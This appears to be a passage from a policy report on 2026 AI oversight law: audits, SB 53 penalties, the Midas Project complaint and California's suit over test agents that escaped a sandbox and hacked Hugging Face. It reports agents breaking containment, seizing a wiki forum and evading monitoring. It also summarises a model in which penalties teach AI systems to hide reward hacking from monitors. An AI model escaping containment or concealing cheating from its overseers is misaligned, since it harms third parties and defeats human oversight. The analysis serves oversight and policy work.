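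The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after these powers took effect. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" but was more complicated than the title suggests. Requesting documents is a sensible first use of the powers because the answers can show which models are worth testing.

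The Hugging Face attack had already raised doubts about how much the office would learn on its own. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had heard about the attack from a company blog post and urged the office to use its powers more actively. The Commission has since opened three channels through which it could learn of such incidents sooner. Anyone can complain about a suspected violation in the office's area of responsibility, companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and people who work with providers can report violations confidentially. For example, the maker of a homework app could use the second channel if a model's documentation didn't explain a known weakness.

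Staffing may limit what the office can do with these powers. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If each evaluation took six people four months, the whole unit could complete at most 18 a year. The EU also appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, which will help if they have time.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

The Illinois audit duty begins in 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the duty applies. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Its report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks, model reports and related duties, explain any material deviation, and assess internal controls in detail. The developer must publish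 a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

The act bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it forbids payment that depends on the result. The developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it the next year. An auditor that depends on one large client has a reason to be lenient even if its fee is fixed. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free computing credits like those METR has received would count as one or as permitted payment.

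The developer can impose security rules on the auditor, such as requiring it to review material on the premises and limiting its notes and copies. These restrictions make sense for model weights or weapons tests. But an auditor that leaves without notes will struggle to defend its conclusion a year later, and nobody else can check its work. One solution would be to keep the auditor's notes sealed at the company and allow only the auditor or a court to open them.

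Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as covering compliance with the whole act, but the statute refers only to "the requirements of this Section". The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, though an auditor could still examine incidents indirectly because the framework must cover them. Ordinary user reports are further from the audit's scope, and a company could pass its audit even if it had lost a third of the reports users sent.

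The state won't automatically see the full audit report either. The developer is only required to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and the attorney general, and even if they request access, the developer may still make the redactions the act allows. The state should at least compare the grounds for each redaction with the text around it.

Readers of the first reports should start with the methods section, which must state what kinds of information the auditor reviewed. An auditor that drew its own sample of safety tests and reran them has much better evidence than one that read the company's policies and spoke to its managers, because the second auditor has learned only how the company says it works.

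### California's two laws on auditors

California instead regulated the auditors, without requiring any developer to hire one. Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* that Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, citing "concerns raised in recent incidents".

SB 813 creates a status called *independent verification organization* (IVO) for auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish the rules for obtaining and losing this status by 1 January 2028, though the first organizations may be designated later. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must consult working groups that include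 safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. Covered audits are those that assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an audit of a developer's compliance with SB 53 should count. People can report an auditor's misconduct through the registry, and the agency can investigate and remove the auditor.

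| Question | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What does it create? | A voluntary status for expert auditors | A compulsory registry for auditors |
| When? | Rules by 1 January 2028 | Registry by 1 January 2029 |
| Must a developer have an audit? | No | No |
| What must auditors report to the state? | Methods, and changes in governance or funding | Information about themselves, which the state publishes |

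SB 813 expressly does not require companies to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) or undergo an audit before developing or releasing a model, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. IVOs must report their methods to the agency and the legislature every year, but they don't have to include their findings. If an IVO discovers that a developer ignores its own safety framework, SB 813 doesn't require anyone to tell the public.

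Companies have some reason to volunteer for an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. A developer that expects lawsuits may want such evidence, but may prefer not to have it if it expects a bad result. The companies that most need an audit are therefore the least likely to buy one.

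Both laws became weaker in the legislature. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. According to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore apply to the company within days of signing a favorable report, unless another of the act's independence rules prevented it.

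### How much verification SB 53 needs

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that SB 53 provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". In its view, enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, so the state will probably catch only egregious violations. It also objects that a developer could write a framework that promises almost nothing and then comply with it. California's new laws supply qualified auditors but resolve neither problem, because developers can still decline audits and write weak frameworks.

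*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, takes a more favorable view. Like the California report that preceded the law, it values disclosure as evidence for later policy, and it argues that SB 53's approach gives government bodies the power to verify companies' claims. How California implements the law now, including how much detail it expects in frameworks and how it sorts incident reports, will affect its oversight for years. But the report concludes that California needs to strengthen its system of outside evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

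Both sides see SB 53 as a first step and disagree mainly about how much California can do with the powers it has. The incident reports and internal-use summaries give the state material to check, but the critics are right that the power to receive a company's account does not include the power to test it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for filling this gap. It argues that publication alone can't establish whether a developer is safe, because many important details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. Auditors would therefore get secure access to models, training records and staff, check the company's claims and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on.

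Audits differ in how much they prove, so Brundage and colleagues define four *AI Assurance Levels*. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and reviews the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A company could therefore pass any audit done today while hiding something important.

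Their audits would be broader than the Illinois ones, covering social harms such as addiction to AI and help with self-harm as well as misuse, faulty behavior and security. An auditor could therefore examine how a company handled the mother's complaint about dieting advice. Each finding would also state the conditions under which it is valid and would lapse when they change. Under the Illinois rules, a developer could replace its main model a week after the audit and keep the favorable report on its website for a year.

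Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that test or insure AI, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. Such organizations could gain money or influence if audits became compulsory, which is a reason to look closely at how the proposal would control auditors, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The proposal calls for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. That body would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

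Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* relies more on auditors' concern for their reputation. It cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company brought down by fraud. But the fear of collapse didn't stop Andersen from approving those accounts, so the example supports outside supervision of auditors at least as well as it supports trusting them.

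### Objections from companies

In *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Johnson (2026) describes lawmakers as still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits. Companies and their lawyers have raised several of these pitfalls, and opposition began well before the current laws. The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group, opposed AB 1405 in August 2025.

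An audit can create legal risk for a company, in addition to the auditor's fee. Cooley warns that an audit report can become a roadmap for regulators and evidence in lawsuits, and it advises companies to review how legal privilege, the right to keep communications with their lawyers confidential, applies. A safety team that expects opposing lawyers to read its notes may stop writing down its doubts, which would leave the auditor with less to check. One possible answer is to give companies legal protection for problems they report and fix promptly, while leaving them fully liable for problems they hide.

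Companies that operate nationwide worry that state rules will differ. Levi and colleagues call the state laws an emerging patchwork, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine sees substantial harmony among them. Only one state so far requires audits of frontier developers, so no company faces conflicting audit mandates. Rules for auditors could diverge sooner. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing them, according to the Transparency Coalition, and a bill could follow early in 2027. SB 813 at least requires California's agency to align its criteria with existing standards and accept work done for similar requirements where practicable. Illinois could limit the divergence by accepting auditors that California has designated.

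The shortage of qualified auditors is the hardest objection to answer. So few companies meet the thresholds that few audits would be needed, but each one needs people who understand frontier models and don't depend on the company. The same few experts advise governments and work for developers. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report, one has since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. Strict waiting periods would make auditors more independent but would also leave fewer of them available. A reasonable compromise would be a one-year waiting period for the person who signs the audit report and a shorter one for junior staff.

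Illinois's audits begin a year before California's registry has to open, so the first auditors may have no state credential. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before audits become mandatory. Regulators could use 2027 for a trial of their own. Without waiting for qualified auditors, two investigators could send 200 test reports to each of the large chatbot services and publish how many received an answer.

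## What happens when a disclosure is false, incomplete or not followed

When a check reveals a problem, a regulator has to decide whether the company broke a law and which one. The company may have failed to publish a required document, or published something misleading, such as a model report that gives only the better of two test scores. Or it may have broken its own published commitment, for example by releasing a model without the outside evaluation it promised in its safety framework. Anyone can check online whether a document is missing, but proving that a statement was misleading or that staff ignored a commitment usually takes internal records.

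### What the penalties amount to

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The cap is the same whether a disclosure is false, incomplete or not followed. New York's cap is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, EconoTimes reports. The European laws set most of their limits as a share of worldwide turnover. The last column below shows each limit for a company with just over $500 million in revenue, the American threshold for a large developer.

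| Law | Missing document | Misleading statement | Broken commitment | Maximum at $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million, if the commitment is in the company's framework | $1 million per violation (0.2% of revenue) |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | The same | The same, at least if the company falsely says it complied | $1 million, then $3 million (0.6%) |
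| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same, for false answers to the Commission | The same, if the company also breached the act | €15 million, as long as a euro is worth more than a dollar |
| DSA | 6% of turnover | 1%, for false answers to the Commission | 6%, if the Commission had made the commitment binding | $30 million, or $5 million for a false answer |

A $1 million fine is about 17 hours of revenue for this company and 26 minutes for a developer with $20 billion in revenue. Five violations would cost at most $5 million in California and $13 million in New York.

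These totals depend on what counts as one violation, which SB 53 doesn't define. If a developer leaves the risk summary out of a model report and keeps the report online for 100 days, the state could allege one violation or 100. SB 53's penalty clause also names only large developers, although smaller ones must publish a basic model report too.

The DSA lets the Commission add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about $68,000 a day for the company in the table. A daily penalty suits a badly designed reporting channel because the company pays more the longer it takes to fix it. Meta could face such penalties if it misses the deadline for its new two-click reporting tool. The American frontier laws don't require figures on user complaints, so a case against a chatbot company for publishing false ones in the United States would have to rely on general consumer law.

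SB 53's ban on misleading statements doesn't cover a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that publishes a wrong test score by honest mistake should avoid a fine. If it repeats the score after its engineers have found the error, it can no longer claim good faith.

### The Midas Project's allegation

The first serious public test of SB 53 concerns risk ratings that OpenAI apparently never published. On 14 September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had accused the company of breaking the law at least three times that year.

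In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires. It names four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Forlini, OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three tiers in every category. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but none of the three model reports gave a tier for any category.

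OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level. It described the May document as an explanation of how its practices fit legal requirements.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is less strict than the allegation suggests. It says the company uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable". It defines tiers for three of the categories but none for manipulation, where it describes the company's approach as "exploratory". OpenAI promises to publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches, but does not expressly promise a tier for each model.

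Other passages support the Midas Project's case. The document states that it "is our Frontier AI Framework" under California law, which makes it hard to argue that only the Preparedness Framework counts. It also states without qualification that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category before accepting the remaining risk.

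OpenAI's defense is therefore stronger in some categories than in others. It has a good answer on cyberattacks, because the "critical" rating describes much the same abilities as the new framework's third tier, and a reader can work out one from the other. The company never defined a tier for manipulation, so it had none to leave out. Loss of control is the hardest category for it to explain because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk, so readers have no older rating to use instead.

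OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does cover related matters at length, including whether the model obeys restrictions, fakes good behavior or evades monitoring, and outside evaluators ran some of the tests. Much of this is the evidence someone would need to choose a tier. For example, the framework's second tier covers models that can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. But readers still have to guess which tier OpenAI would have chosen.

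Internal records could settle most of the dispute. The framework says OpenAI documents a justification for accepting each model's risks, so the attorney general could ask for the three justifications and check their dates.

| What the records might show | What would follow |
|---|---|
| Staff chose a tier for loss of control before each release | OpenAI probably followed its framework, but may have left a required result out of its model reports |
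| Staff assessed loss of control without using tiers | The case turns on whether tiers were "appropriate and practicable" |
| Staff did not assess loss of control | OpenAI broke its commitment |
| Staff chose the tiers only after the complaint | OpenAI probably broke its commitment, and the later record doesn't repair it |

SB 53 separately requires model reports to include risk summaries, and OpenAI may have published too little to meet that requirement even if it followed its framework. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if the state proved a violation for each release, or $9 million if a court counted every missing tier in the three categories that have tiers.

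The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that its Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the watchdog had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The rule's drafters may well have meant what OpenAI now says, but a company that may explain an unclear rule after releasing a model can always choose the reading that permits the release.

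### Why enforcement may lead companies to promise less

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are" and that the law only makes companies follow through. A company's lawyers will see that publishing a rule exposes it to accusations of breaking that rule. If OpenAI had never mentioned tiers, nobody could accuse it of leaving them out. The easiest way to avoid another accusation is to delete the tiers, or to add "where appropriate" to every sentence that mentions them.

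KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported the Future of Life Institute's warning that many frontier developers are quietly walking back safety commitments. Some companies had weakened their promises before SB 53 took effect, so the warning doesn't show that the law caused the retreat. A fine of 17 hours' revenue also gives a company little reason to rewrite its framework. Companies probably worry more that opposing lawyers will quote a broken promise in a larger lawsuit.

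Several rules push the other way:

- A large developer must still write something about each of SB 53's ten subjects, and justify any material weakening in public.
- New York's demand for detail gives that state an argument against an empty framework.
- The ban on misleading statements also applies outside the framework. A developer that promises little there can't safely boast of strict testing in an interview.
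- Under the EU AI Act, the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code of practice into account when it sets a fine, so a firm promise can bring some benefit.

None of these sets a minimum standard, so developers still have an incentive to write vague frameworks. A state could reduce it by requiring developers to rewrite any framework that is too vague to violate. It might also give only a warning to a developer that misses a precise target but says so at once and explains why.

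### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

The largest case so far, California's suit against OpenAI, relies on older laws. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack, AI agents running on those models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved roughly 700 agents. Hugging Face said that the agents were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI traced the agents to its own tests.

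In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that state officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for incident reports. Nobody had died or been injured. Senator Scott Wiener told Pho that the governor should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047. OpenAI had disclosed the attack voluntarily, and in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

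California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on what the company told the public about its testing. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control, constant oversight, robust monitoring and test environments secure enough to keep the models from causing damage outside. The state says OpenAI actually removed safeguards from the models for testing, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped.

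The complaint also says OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. The two counts may use different definitions of losing control, which could include both an agent contacting a website it was told to avoid and one breaking into another company. Readers can't judge the figures without knowing how OpenAI classified the incidents. No American law required OpenAI to publish such a count, so the state would have to argue that publishing 27 misled people, or that the other incidents contradict what the company said about its controls.

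Bonta's office had served a subpoena on 30 September. According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to detail all the incidents it knew about. It handed over public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. If that is accurate, the state knows there were more than 80 incidents but can't tell which were dangerous.

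OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, and to stronger safeguards. He objected that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

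That objection has some support. METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). But a common weakness doesn't excuse a false statement about it. If OpenAI's rivals made similar assurances, the state could sue them as well.

### The legal grounds

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a law on public nuisances, which are conditions that interfere with rights a whole community shares. It does not cite SB 53, but SB 53 could still matter indirectly because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over a business practice that another statute makes unlawful.

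These older laws have advantages for the state. To prove a fraudulent practice, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people, but not that the company meant to deceive them. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any statement, so a judge who finds the assurances too vague to be false could still order OpenAI to change how it tests models. But OpenAI could answer that an attack on one company did not interfere with the rights of a community, and a court may agree.

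The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of money improperly obtained and the surrender of any profits from them. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. The state would have to prove 200 violations against each defendant for the combined penalties to reach $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53. But if a court counted each of 100,000 misled customers as a separate violation, the maximum would be $250 million for each defendant. A broad consumer law can therefore expose a large company to higher penalties than a specialized AI law with a fixed cap.

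### Consumer-protection actions over safety claims

Consumer law also covers the everyday harms that the frontier laws leave out. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 (Fortune, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). Eight more state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users.

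User reports could become important evidence in such cases. Suppose that by April a company had upheld 400 reports of its chatbot giving advice on how to hide eating disorders, and in May it advertised the chatbot as safe for teenagers. The state could use the company's log of reports to argue that it knew the claim was misleading. A company that had made its report button hard to find would have fewer reports in its log and might look less culpable as a result.

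The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The commission reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission is using its long-standing power to examine unfair or deceptive practices, so it can question companies about their safety claims without a new AI law. A subpoena is only a demand for information and doesn't mean that either company did anything wrong.

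### When hiding a problem pays

The California suit could also discourage other developers from counting and reporting losses of control. OpenAI told the state about more than 80, and that number is now prominent in a complaint against it. Investigators would have no such number to quote from a developer that never kept count.

A company that discovers a problem can compare the cost of reporting it with the expected cost of hiding it. Hiding is cheaper if:

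*p* × *H* + *C* < *R*

Here *p* is the chance that someone discovers the problem, *H* is what discovery would cost the company, *C* is the cost of hiding it, and *R* is the cost of reporting it. *H* and *R* include lost sales and lawsuits as well as fines.

Suppose reporting would lead to a $1 million fine and $4 million in lost business, for a total cost of $5 million. Hiding costs $500,000, and discovery would cost another $10 million because customers and courts react badly to a cover-up. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected cost of hiding is 0.1 × $10 million + $500,000, or $1.5 million. Hiding stays cheaper until the chance of discovery reaches 45%. The table shows the effect of a legislature changing one part of this hypothetical example at a time, and then three together.

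| Change | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $1.5 million | Hiding |
| Fine for the problem rises by $10 million, reported or not | $15 million | $2.5 million | Hiding, by far more |
| No fine after a prompt report | $4 million | $1.5 million | Hiding |
| Chance of discovery rises to 50% | $5 million | $5.5 million | Reporting |
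| Extra $40 million fine for hiding | $5 million | $5.5 million | Reporting |
| No fine after a prompt report, 25% chance of discovery, extra $5 million fine for hiding | $4 million | $4.25 million | Reporting |

A larger fine for the problem itself makes hiding the problem more attractive, because a company that reports it is certain to pay the fine, while one that hides it probably won't. Waiving the fine isn't enough in this example, since most of the cost of reporting comes from lost business. Combining three moderate changes works, although none of them would be enough alone. SB 53 caps the penalty for a single violation at $1 million, so California couldn't use it to impose the extra $5 million.

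### A model of concealed misbehavior

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, derives a similar condition for AI models in training. Developers often train a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, and some models learn to cheat. If the developer withholds the reward whenever a monitor catches the cheating, the model may stop, or it may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In Hochberg's mathematical model, concealed cheating beats open cheating when:

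*d*<sub>O</sub> − *d*<sub>K</sub> > *c*

The first two terms are the chances that the monitor catches open and concealed cheating, and *c* is the extra cost of concealment as a share of the reward. If the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, and concealment costs a tenth of the reward, the difference of 0.6 is well above 0.1, so training favors concealment. If cheating itself costs another twentieth of the reward, the monitor would have to catch more than 85% of concealed cheating to make its expected net reward negative on tasks the model can't solve honestly. On tasks the model is confident it can solve, the penalty can restore honest work.

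Adding a penalty to the loss of reward increases the advantage of concealed cheating over open cheating. A large enough penalty can still deter both, but in one of Hochberg's examples it would have to exceed 8.7 times the reward. Two other remedies work better in Hochberg's analysis. The developer can remove the reward for cheating, for instance by fixing the flawed test that made the cheating possible. Or it can reward the AI model for admitting that it can't solve a task, and check a sample of those admissions so that the AI model doesn't use them to avoid work.

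Hochberg analyzes the training of AI models, not companies, and he writes that the application to language models is untested. His reanalysis of 266 published training runs also gives reason to be cautious about concluding that penalties always backfire. In 21 of 29 runs without a penalty, the model's results on a visible test differed widely from its results on the full set of tests, a possible sign of gaming. This happened in only 13 of 90 runs with the largest penalty.

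The comparison with companies has limits. A training process repeats a task thousands of times and reinforces whatever earns the reward, while a company may face a few serious incidents a year. Its staff have consciences and careers to protect, and one of them can expose a secret years later. But a company can also work out in advance that hiding something would benefit it, rather than discovering this by trial and error.

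Still, both remedies have counterparts in law. If a company hides a failed test to release a model, making it give up the profits from that model removes the reward for hiding the failure. California's demand for OpenAI's profits could have this effect if the state proves its case. The other remedy, rewarding an honest admission, resembles leniency for companies that report their own problems.

Hochberg recommends that developers report incidents, near misses and fixes to an independent body, and say whether an independent monitor confirmed each fix, because developers hold nearly all the relevant data. He notes that OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about its agents' takeover of a little-known German wiki forum for weeks before the press revealed it.

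### Leniency for prompt reports

SB 53 scales the fine to the severity of the violation but promises no reduction to a company that reports itself. An older American aviation program, which Hochberg mentions as a precedent for collecting reports of near misses, does offer leniency. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days, through a system NASA runs, can usually avoid a penalty. Crimes, accidents and deliberate violations don't qualify. Regulators give up some fines but learn about dangers they would otherwise discover only after a crash.

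The case for copying this protection is strongest for near misses inside AI companies, because outsiders have almost no chance of discovering them. The main objection is that a company could deliberately take a risk, knowing that a prompt report would protect it. It might also hide a serious failure among hundreds of trivial reports, or report it only after a journalist has called. People who were harmed may reasonably object that the state has forgiven the company for injuring them in exchange for a report.

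Conditions can meet most of these objections. The company should report within a short fixed period, and before it learns that a regulator or journalist is investigating. It should hand over the underlying records, and lose the protection if it leaves out something important. The leniency should cover only the fine, so victims could still sue and the company would still have to repair the problem. Deliberate and repeated violations should not qualify. With a report like OpenAI's count of more than 80 incidents, a regulator could offer to waive fines only for the incidents the company described fully.

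The same terms could apply to figures on user reports. Suppose a chatbot company finds that its last quarterly table left out 1,000 complaints because nobody was reading one of its inboxes. It tells the regulator within ten days, publishes the old and corrected totals side by side, and explains the cause. The regulator could waive the fine but require the company to answer all 1,000 people, starting with anyone who said someone was in danger.
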